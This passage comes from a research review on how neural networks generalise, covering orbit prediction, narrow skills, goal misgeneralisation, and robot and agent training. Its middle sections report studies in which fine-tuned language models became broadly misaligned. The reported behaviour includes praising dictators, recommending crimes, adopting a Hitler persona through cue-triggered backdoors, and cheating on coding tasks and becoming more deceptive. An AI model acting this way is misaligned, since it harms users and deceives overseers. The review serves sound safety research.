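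The test may have been somewhat unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the network could learn little about that mass from the positions, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The comparison model that did recover Newton's law received the masses directly. But the lack of mass information doesn't easily explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the examples included forces on those same planets.

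Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighbouring intervals started with unrelated embeddings, much like matching words in the separately numbered copies of English. After training, the embeddings still gave only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. A network needs a better measure of the distance *r* than this to calculate 1/*r*² reliably.

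Liu and colleagues gave their network plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses to orbits, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they also limited how far back it could look. Over a short time *Δt*, the next position is approximately

*next* = 2 × *current* − *previous* + *acceleration* × *Δt*²

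A network that receives only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, and hence the force per unit of mass. A network that receives a long history can extend the ellipse without representing force. Liu and colleagues report that networks with a short history developed internal representations of force.

The simulated orbits were simpler than those in the original test, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so this isn't a full repeat. It does show that a transformer can predict orbits accurately and also learn a usable law. The network learned whichever solution its inputs and design made easiest, and both solutions predicted orbits well.

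### Can a narrow skill stand alone?

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found obstacles both to training a system on one job alone and to cutting the part relevant to that job out of a larger model. If skills were self-contained, a developer who wanted a system for one job could do either.

The networks received strings of 64 ones and zeros. In each of four basic tasks, the network had to say whether the number of ones in four particular places was odd or even. A combined task asked the same question about all 16 places. The combined answer follows easily from the basic ones. For example, if three of the groups have an odd number of ones and the fourth has an even number, the total is odd.

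None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. When training also included the basic tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task, usually within 200 million examples. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, probably because the first layer could solve the basic tasks and the second could combine the results.

Questions about odd and even numbers are an extreme case, because someone who checks 15 of the 16 places still has only a 50% chance of being right, no better than guessing. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text. In the earlier experiments with lists, models learned the single steps by practising whole sequences, so a network can sometimes learn simple skills while practising complex ones.

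Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied the opposite case, in which tasks of the same type never combine. In their model, the strength *R* of a skill grows with training time *T* as

*R* / *S* = 1 / (1 + (*S* / *R*₀ − 1) e^(−2*ηpST*))

Here *S* is the skill's full strength, *R*₀ its starting strength, *η* the learning rate and *p* the share of training examples that use the skill. Since *p* and *T* appear only as a product, a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn, and other skills affect it only by taking up training time. After the researchers fitted one constant to a network trained on a single skill, the model predicted when a small network would learn each of five. If real skills were like this, training on one alone would be the quickest way to learn it. Presumably some real skills depend on others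 and some don't, and it is hard to tell in advance which do.

Removing a skill was also difficult. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of tasks that used separate parts of the input, so a network had no need to mix the two. They removed the neurons that mattered least to one family and briefly retrained the network on that family's combined task. The network could often still recover some of its ability at the other family. The skills were more mixed in some networks than in others, depending on the random starting point of training.

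However, further training on the wanted family, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, separated the skills. After that, the unwanted skill didn't return, no matter how many neurons were removed. The mixing therefore came from ordinary training and wasn't required by the tasks.

Michaud and colleagues found a similar lack of clear boundaries in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that they tried to reduce to a specialist in Python code. After some retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. Pruning was still a more efficient way to get a small Python model than training one from scratch. But they didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so pruning may have made the model smaller without making it much more specialised. A more sophisticated method might also find a boundary, since individual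 neurons may be the wrong units to look at.

### Good answers from fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose a hypothesis that could connect several of these failures. They suggest that ordinary training tends to produce fractured representations, which split knowledge that belongs together into separate, partly redundant pieces. These pieces also become entangled with unrelated ones, so behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. They contrast this with a common belief that representations improve as networks grow. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that such flaws are largely invisible on the distribution researchers normally use to judge a network, but it doesn't test the hypothesis.

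The orbit network looks fractured, with a different law of gravity for each sample, and Michaud and colleagues' networks were often entangled. But the modular addition network learned one compact procedure through ordinary training with weight decay, and the orbit network formed a much better representation after changes to its inputs and design. The hypothesis can't hold for all training, and it will be hard to use until someone can say when it holds.

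To test it, researchers would need to measure how fractured a network is and check whether that predicts its failures on new tasks. The closest evidence comes from Vafa and colleagues' work on Othello. Networks that did better on the random labels also tended to do better when fine-tuned on new questions about the board, such as which player had more discs. The correlation was strong, but the comparison covered only five kinds of network, all trained on simple sequences.

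## Do goals and habits spread more easily than skills?

A system's abilities are what it can do, and its tendencies are what it does when it could act in several ways. A chess player who knows two openings but nearly always plays one has two abilities and one tendency. Researchers measure an ability by setting a task and counting successes, and a tendency by leaving the choice open and counting how often a behaviour occurs. Training can change one without the other, as when supervised fine-tuning on mathematics made a model carry out harmful requests more often.

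### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (networks that choose actions) on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

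Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded. If it had fallen into the first pit, its ability would have failed to generalise instead. To make the difference precise, they compare two probabilities for the agent's path *τ* through the new environment:

*p_agent(τ)* > *p_device(τ)*

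Goal misgeneralisation can be defined by comparing two probabilities of the path a system takes. The first is averaged over agents that each pursue some goal, and the second over ways of acting that pursue none. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the first probability is higher on average across the system's paths and the reward is low.

Running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favour learning one over the other. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that placing training coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect the coin wherever it appeared.

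Counting collected coins alone would hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The route to the end of a level often passes through the coin, and the trained agent kept moving right when it missed the coin.

Part of this failure may be a missing ability, since an agent that never had to tell the coin from the end of the level may be unable to recognise a coin elsewhere. A second game that Langosco and colleagues used avoids this problem. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys were plentiful, the agent routinely gathered them all before opening the remaining chests, although it was able to open them sooner.

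### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Training often leaves open which goal an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such choices from an agent's training history.

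Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents had a second stage of training with a different object. For some, the training mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. Brown and Young then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been a training goal. They ran 100 mazes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

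The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the gem result, so the feature an agent follows probably depends on details such as how distinct the objects look.

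To predict the scores from training alone, Brown and Young assume that an object's value *v* is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The probability of choosing object A over object B is then

*P(A)* = e^(*v_A*) / (1 + e^(*v_A*) + e^(*v_B*))

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed level, about 1.4 in the fitted model. Suppose all features start at zero and gain value equally fast:

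| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Red already has a value of 0.7 after training on the cross, so the second stage adds only 0.7, split between red and diamond. The agent gains a weak interest in diamonds but would still choose a red cross, worth 1.75, over the red diamond it trained on last. The real agents also kept their early goals, and a feature shared between the stages hindered the learning of new features. In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another.

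For training histories left out of the fitting, the average KL divergence between predicted and actual choices was 0.153. Assigning equal probability to all three outcomes gives 0.368, and scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices give 0.092, so the method closes most of the gap between the two. On the data used for fitting, it identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the outcome of reaching neither. Ignoring the order of training made the predictions only slightly worse. The agents all had the same network design, with one training run each, so the fitted values may not apply elsewhere. Still, the study shows that a tendency the reward did not determine can follow regular rules.

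### Harmful answers from insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it occurred in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

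The original study had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning also made a reasoning model, o3-mini, misaligned when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. Since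 a reward is only a number, the model can't have copied a malicious style from example answers.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that other researchers have found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and that such models can still refuse directly harmful requests. But the effect doesn't always appear. When *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary chat into the training of six models, only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks, although it became more deceptive. Nadaf did not reproduce the teaching control's result in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where training on insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and training on the same code presented as teaching material led to 4.5–8.0%.

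Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such habits spread. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and counted the same behaviour in others. The two rates followed a line like the one that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers:

*Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere)* ≈ *α* + *β Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)*

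*Φ⁻¹* converts a rate into standard deviations of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Flattery was about as common in new subjects as in the trained one, but unsafe advice spread less evenly. A line fitted to four of the models explained a median of 94% of the variation in the fifth model's flattery in new subjects, and 67% of the variation in its unsafe advice.

### Victorian birds

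Harmless training data can also have broad effects. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, showed this in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it answered requests for a bird species with names used only in the nineteenth century. The model then behaved in other contexts as if it were living in that century. It gave the number of American states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made it behave as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s.

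In another experiment, the training data contained 90 individually harmless facts that fitted Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The model put them together, took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned. Another model was trained to have the protective goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the opposite goals. Its fine-tuning data mentioned neither that year nor the opposite goals, so it must have drawn on what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

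### Is a change of character simpler than a local rule?

At least two hypotheses fit the bird names. The model might answer as a nineteenth-century speaker in general, or only when someone asks about birds. Betley and colleagues compare them using Bayes' rule:

*P(general | data)* / *P(local | data)* = [*P(data | general)* / *P(data | local)*] × [*P(general)* / *P(local)*]

Both hypotheses predict the training answers equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The choice therefore depends on the second ratio, which compares how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand. Pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers, but presumably none who sound Victorian only when naming birds, so the general character should be easier for the network to represent. The same argument applies to insecure code, because pretraining text also contains examples of malicious characters.

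Turner and colleagues tested this in 2025 with bad medical advice. According to Betley and colleagues, a model that gave bad advice only on medicine needed a larger parameter norm (a measure of the parameters' overall size) to fit the training data equally well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) also found the general solution easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Soligo and colleagues added a term based on the KL divergence to the loss to find solutions that avoided broad misalignment. So narrow solutions exist, but ordinary training tends to miss them. None of the learning-rate schedules that Zhang and colleagues tried gave a clearly narrower solution at the same training loss.

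Training only part of the network can limit the spread, however. Mukherjee and colleagues trained either the first three layers or the last three on unsafe medical advice. For the spread to do-it-yourself advice, the slope *β* was 0.63 with the first layers and 0.37 with the last. At these slopes, if unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself answers would rise from 16% to about 36% with the first layers trained, and to about 26% with the last.

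Evidence from inside the networks also favours a general change. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activity into features and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf compared a Qwen model's activity when it was told that the speaker was reckless with its activity when told that the speaker was cautious, and used the comparison to find a small set of directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. The block also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which suggests that the narrow behaviour and the broader misalignment used the same internal mechanism. But this was one model, and because the block stopped all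 bad advice, the experiment can't show whether the model could have learned a rule limited to the training topic.

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning merely weakens the effects of safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some misalignment even after training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, though they found more after training on the most downvoted ones. This fits a general loss of earlier training. But Wang and colleagues produced strong misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing that training can't be the whole cause.

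### Habits that wait for a cue

If fine-tuning always changed a model's general character, the new behaviour should appear everywhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found many cases in which it appeared only when a question resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. For the teaching version, it was a sentence about preparing a class. The shares of misaligned answers were:

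| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

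In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user claimed to be bored on a fishing trip. The harmful behaviour spread well beyond recipes, but only in a narrow set of contexts.

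The Bayesian argument can account for the mixed data, since a cook who is malicious only about fish is a better explanation for thousands of safe recipes than one who is malicious in general. The teaching result is harder to account for. Every request gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, so a malicious character wasn't needed to explain it, and the training data contained no ordinary chats to hold the behaviour back. Yet GPT-4.1 became misaligned under that framing and almost nowhere else, while GPT-4o showed barely any misalignment under it (0.3%).

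Some cues worked through their wording more than their meaning. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The model then nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given that instruction, but almost never did without it or a similar instruction. In some runs, it claimed to be Hitler even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

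The argument from simplicity is therefore best read as an account of which solution training favours when more than one fits the data. It still needs a measure of simplicity that researchers can apply before they see the result, and Betley and colleagues say they have no general theory of this kind. The parameter norm is a start, but researchers have to train both solutions before they can compare their norms.

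### Why a tendency has less to learn

A habit can spread to another subject just by changing which answers a model gives, out of those it could already give, whereas getting better at law requires the model to know more law or reason better about it. For example, a model that starts recommending bank robberies after fine-tuning could already write about them. Wang and colleagues could produce misaligned answers from the original GPT-4o by strengthening one feature, without any fine-tuning, so the model already had the ability to give such answers.

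Some of the skill transfer that researchers report may therefore be transfer of a tendency to use the skill. For example, one model probably carried over a habit of checking its results from Countdown puzzles to AIME problems.

The experiments give good evidence that something that shapes how a model answers is shared between subjects, since one small set of directions affected many of them. The same may not be true of what the model knows. The Hitler and *Terminator* experiments come closer to showing integrated knowledge, because the model had to connect its new training with facts from pretraining. But those facts are famous and appear in many forms in pretraining text, unlike the invented facts that models failed to reverse.

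The rates are also hard to compare. A rise from zero to 6% in harmful answers is alarming, but a six-point gain on a mathematics test would count as modest transfer. A fairer test would teach a habit and some new knowledge in the same training run, for example by fine-tuning a model on reckless medical advice about invented drugs. Researchers could then measure how often the model gave reckless financial advice and how often it named a drug when given only the drug's effects.

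## Does more varied training make a narrow skill general?

The CoinRun researchers knew which wrong rule their agents had learned, so they could add training levels where it failed. Developers usually don't know in advance which wrong rule a network will learn, so they hope that training it on enough different tasks will make it general, even in ways they didn't plan for.

### When memorising stops paying

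One proposed mechanism is that variety changes which solution takes up the least room in the network. Suppose each task is to add a fixed number *k* to any number from 0 to 99, with a different *k* for each task. The network could memorise 100 answers per task. Alternatively, it could learn to add, which might take up as much room as 2,000 memorised answers, and then store only the value of *k* for each task. The totals are:

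| Number of tasks | Memorising every answer | Learning to add |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,005 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,020 |
| 21 | 2,100 | 2,021 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 2,200 |

If memorising a task costs *m*, the shared procedure costs *S*, and each task costs a further *s* once the network has that procedure, then sharing is cheaper for *N* tasks when

*N* > *S* / (*m* − *s*)

The threshold here is just over 20 tasks, so one more task of the same kind can change which solution needs fewer resources.

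The grokking experiments fit this account, since networks generalised sooner when they had more two-step examples for each stored fact. But training doesn't always find a shared procedure. Models trained on several copies of English still learned much of the language separately for each copy. A shared procedure also only has to work on the training tasks. If every *k* is below 100, no answer exceeds 198, so a network could use one method for all its tasks and still be unable to add 4,738.

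### Thresholds in games and regression

Karl Cobbe and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in 16 video games whose levels a program generates at random. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. With few training levels, agents did much better on those levels than on new ones, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose once the number of levels passed a certain point. We would expect this if a shared skill had become easier to learn than thousands of separate routes.

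Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to work out a hidden linear rule from a few example inputs and outputs in the prompt. Networks trained on few rules treated each new problem as if it used one of those rules. Past a certain number of training rules, networks solved problems with unseen rules about as well as a standard statistical method.

In both studies, the test tasks came from the same source as the training tasks. The results therefore show when a network stops relying on memory, but not whether its skill extends beyond the range it trained on. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this by leaving out part of the range. Each of their tasks was a list of ten weights, *w*, and each example gave ten inputs, *x*, and their weighted sum:

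*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀

The squares of the weights always added up to 1, so each task was a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. The researchers trained separate networks on tasks from caps of different sizes around one pole, from 15° (measured from the pole to the cap's edge) to 180° (the whole sphere). They tested each network on tasks at every distance from the pole.

Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, at least 55° from the nearest training task. When the examples contained random noise, the threshold rose to about 135°.

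These networks succeeded on tasks from a region they were never trained on. A predictor limited to tasks inside the cap could at best pick the nearest one, and the networks did better than that. Still, the missing region was small. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap contains about 94% of all possible tasks. The narrowly trained networks didn't learn the general method, even though the 15° cap contains ten tasks that can be scaled and added together to produce every other task.

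Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks, varying the size of the cap and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new ones even inside the cap. Networks trained on many tasks from a small cap could solve new tasks only inside it. To succeed across the whole sphere, networks needed many tasks spread over a wide range, so the number of tasks alone isn't an adequate measure of variety.

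### The kind of variety matters

More varied training also helps image classifiers in some cases but not others. Avi Cooper and colleagues (2021) trained networks on some objects from many angles and on others from only a few. The networks learned to recognise the second group in new orientations, but only when these were familiar views rotated within the plane of the picture. They did this better when the first group contained more objects, but adding objects didn't help with other new orientations.

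Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, studied the same issue in simulated robot arms. They started from π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and gave it the job of picking up household objects. The starting model succeeded about 30% of the time. They trained it further on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks, where each task was one object in one scene, and compared three methods:

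- imitating the model's own successful attempts;
- leaving the model unchanged and using a critic, a second network that estimates how well an action will turn out, to choose among 32 proposed actions;
- training the model towards the actions that the critic rated highly.

Training on a single task made the robot worse at picking up unseen objects. As the number of tasks grew, the two methods with a critic stopped causing forgetting and began to improve performance. Success rose by up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and by up to 39 points for new objects. Adding tasks helped imitation much less. Even with 64 tasks, imitation that updated the whole model lowered success on unseen objects by 10.6 points. Learning from its own attempts, which is supposed to protect a model against forgetting, wasn't enough to prevent it here.

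The robot made 200 attempts at each task, so more tasks also meant more data. The 144-task run had 28,800 attempts, compared with 200 for a single task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of extra practice. A smaller experiment separated them by comparing eight scenes containing the same kind of object with eight different objects in one scene each. Training on more scenes gave a 6.6-point advantage in new scenes, and training on more objects gave a 9.4-point advantage on new objects. Variety in objects was more useful overall, because with enough objects the robot improved on both new scenes and new objects, whereas even 16 scenes with one object barely helped with other objects. A new object can require a different grip, while a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees.

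Results for individual objects suggest that the robot benefited mainly from practising on similar ones. With the critic choosing among actions, success on wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%, mainly in the 144-task run, which added bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. Success on forks and knives improved early, when training included spatulas, and levelled off after 64 tasks. Korniak and colleagues suggest that the objects added later were too unlike cutlery to help.

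In a second set of robot tasks, where goals and movements differed much more, training on up to 64 tasks did not improve performance on unseen ones. So the number of tasks needed seems to depend on how similar the tasks are.

### Agents trained in generated environments

Developers now train language models as agents, which work through a task in many steps by calling tools and reading the results. This training requires many practice environments, and writing each one by hand is slow, so researchers generate them automatically.

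Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, start from a mathematical problem that a program has already solved, such as how much stock to order each week. A language model then turns it into a scenario with tools, and the agent has to use the tools to discover numbers such as the demand for each product. The score compares the agent's result *u* with the best possible result *u** and the result of a simple default policy, *u₀*:

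*score* = (*u* − *u₀*) / (*u** − *u₀*)

Scores below 0 count as 0. After training on three families of problem, a model with 35 billion parameters improved as follows:

| Test | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| New problems from the three training families | +0.56 |
| Unseen families of optimisation problem | +0.63 |
| Two groups of families with different decisions or limited access to information | +0.24 and +0.16 |

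It also improved on tests built by other researchers. In a year-long simulation of an online shop, its average closing balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844. The gain in general tool use was much smaller, from 61.3% to 64.1%.

Training didn't teach the model much new mathematics. Before training, it already scored 0.96 on five families of these problems when they were written out in full, but only 0.20 when it had to solve them by acting in an environment. Giving it all the hidden numbers at the start raised the lower score only to 0.23. In one seven-period task, it spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods. After training, it planned across all seven. Planning ahead helps with many kinds of problem, which helps to explain why the model improved as much on unseen families as on the trained ones. But the main comparison is between the model before and after training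 on three families, so it doesn't show that variety caused the transfer. Testing that would require comparing training on one family with training on ten, using the same number of environments in each case.

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, did vary the number of subjects. Terminal agents work by typing commands into a computer. After supervised fine-tuning, Yao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on environments from eight subjects or fewer. In the two-subject run, these were debugging and systems. The percentages of new tasks solved were:

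| Subjects in reinforcement learning | All tasks | Debugging | Systems | Data | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 43.5 | 26.2 | 29.2 | 45.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| 4 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 69.7 |
| 6 | 55.2 | 58.7 | 61.9 | 50.8 | 63.6 |
| 8 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 69.7 |

Training on two subjects produced almost four-fifths of the gain from training on eight, and going beyond four made no clear difference. The two-subject run had only about 800 environments, compared with about 3,500 in the full collection, so some of its shortfall may be due to having fewer environments rather than fewer subjects.

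Yao and colleagues propose that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning give an agent its separate skills, such as searching a file, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches it when to use them. A simple classifier based on 12 behaviours, such as repeating a failed command or checking the result before finishing, ranked a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one 74% of the time. A classifier based on the skills used in each attempt did so only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the list of skills recorded whether the agent used a skill, not how well, so it may understate their importance. Some of the behaviours may also accompany success without causing it. When the researchers rewarded checking, the agent checked more often but didn't solve more tasks, although penalising repetition did help.

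If the proposal is right, variety should matter most in the stage that supplies the skills. Yao and colleagues tested this with two sets of 13,600 demonstrations, one covering a wider range of skills than the other. The models trained on each set did about equally well after supervised fine-tuning, but after the same reinforcement learning, the one trained on the more varied set was clearly ahead. Because the sets were the same size, this is better evidence that variety matters than the comparison between two subjects and eight.

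Transfer can also improve with no added variety. In *SEAL*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 400 tool-use tasks with either ordinary reinforcement learning or a modified version. The modified version gave the agent more informative error messages during training and gave more weight to attempts whose mistakes were easier to identify and correct. On customer-service tasks with unfamiliar tools, the model solved 16.1% before training, 17.2% after ordinary training and 20.8% after modified training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, better feedback may have helped the agent learn how to recover from errors, which is useful with any tool.

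### Making memorised answers useless

Besides making memorising harder, variety can make it insufficient. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a game in which it crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. The controls are labelled A, B, C and D, and each environment randomly assigns them to the four directions. The model could easily memorise all 24 possible assignments, but it would still have to try the controls in a new environment to find out which one applies, and take notes for the next task.

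Training raised success on the first task in an environment from 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. The larger improvement on the fourth task suggests that the model had become better at using what it learned on earlier ones. The model also improved in two kinds of environment it hadn't trained on. In one of these, a simulated computer terminal, it did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on earlier ones, so carrying notes from task to task can't explain the improvement there. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at using feedback within a single task, but say the cause is unclear.

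### Is it generality or coverage?

One objection is that varied training doesn't make a skill more general, but may only add examples until the test falls within the training distribution, as happened with CLIP, whose training data included drawings and paintings. This objection clearly applies to the video games, where the same generator produced the training and test levels. It also partly applies to the robots, which improved most on objects that resembled those in training.

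A skill that works only within the range of tasks covered in training may be enough for a developer who can anticipate what users will ask. Networks trained on too few tasks fail even on new tasks from that range. Whether the skill generalises beyond the range matters when a model is given something its developers didn't anticipate.

If varied training works through coverage, performance should decline with distance from the training examples, whereas a general procedure should work about equally well at any distance, as long as the task calls for the same procedure. Goddard and colleagues' results above 120° fit a general procedure, because performance there barely depended on distance. The robot results fit coverage better. Results for the agents in Shen and colleagues' environments fall between the two, because the gains were just as large on unseen optimisation problems but much smaller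 when the structure of the decisions changed. Gains are an imperfect measure, though, since a model has less room to improve on tests where it already does well.

Several designs could separate the two explanations more clearly:

1. Keep the test tasks fixed and remove every training example within a set distance of them, then add variety only outside that boundary. Coverage of the test region can't improve, so any gain must come from a skill that extends beyond the examples.
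2. Keep the total number of examples fixed while changing how many tasks they come from. This prevents extra practice from looking like a benefit of variety.
3. Add the same number of tasks in two ways, one resembling the test and the other not. If only the similar tasks help, coverage is the better explanation.

The comparison of scenes with objects comes close to the third design. Its result favours coverage, although practice with objects also helped in new scenes. The first design is difficult to use with language models because researchers must choose how to measure the distance between tasks, and because pretraining may have included tasks like those in the test. The most convincing version would train a model from scratch on generated tasks, as Goddard and colleagues did, but with tasks closer to real work than weighted sums.

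### What variety costs

Shen and colleagues put the cost of generating each environment at one to three cents, or roughly $33 to $99 for all 3,300. That doesn't include training the model, and each new family of problems needs its own solver. Varying details within a family costs much less than adding a family, but new families may be what makes an agent more general.

Adding more environments can also lower the quality of the training set. Yao and colleagues checked a large public collection of terminal environments and found problems in more than 60% of them, including graders that accepted wrong solutions. An environment with a bad grader may add variety but also teach the agent to cheat. Training on fewer than 30% of the collection, chosen for quality, produced larger gains than training on all of it, and on one benchmark the average gain was about twice as large.

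If each attempt took a minute, a physical robot would need 480 hours to make the 28,800 attempts in the largest run. Training on several tasks together saves computation. With the critic choosing among actions, 16 separate runs together needed 2.9 times as many training steps as one run on all 16 tasks to achieve similar improvements. But on average, robots trained on a single task did slightly better at that task than those trained on many.

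Goddard and colleagues found a related trade-off. When the prompt contained only a few examples, networks trained on a small cap predicted tasks inside it more accurately than least squares, the standard general method, because their training had already excluded most of the possible answers. Training on a larger cap left more possibilities, so those networks needed more examples to reach the same accuracy.

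## Can failures outside the training distribution be predicted?

No training set covers every input a network will be given, so developers want to predict where it will fail. Suppose a network trained on clear photographs of animals is given blurred ones. A developer might predict that accuracy will fall, that it will fall from 95% to 80%, or that the network will label most of the blurred animals as cats. These predictions need different evidence, and a method that works for one may not work for another.

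### Drifting towards a constant answer

Many researchers expected networks to give confident and arbitrary answers to strange inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that answers often drift towards a particular constant as inputs become less familiar. It is the constant *c* that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

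*c*\* = the value of *c* that minimises (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*c*, *yᵢ*)

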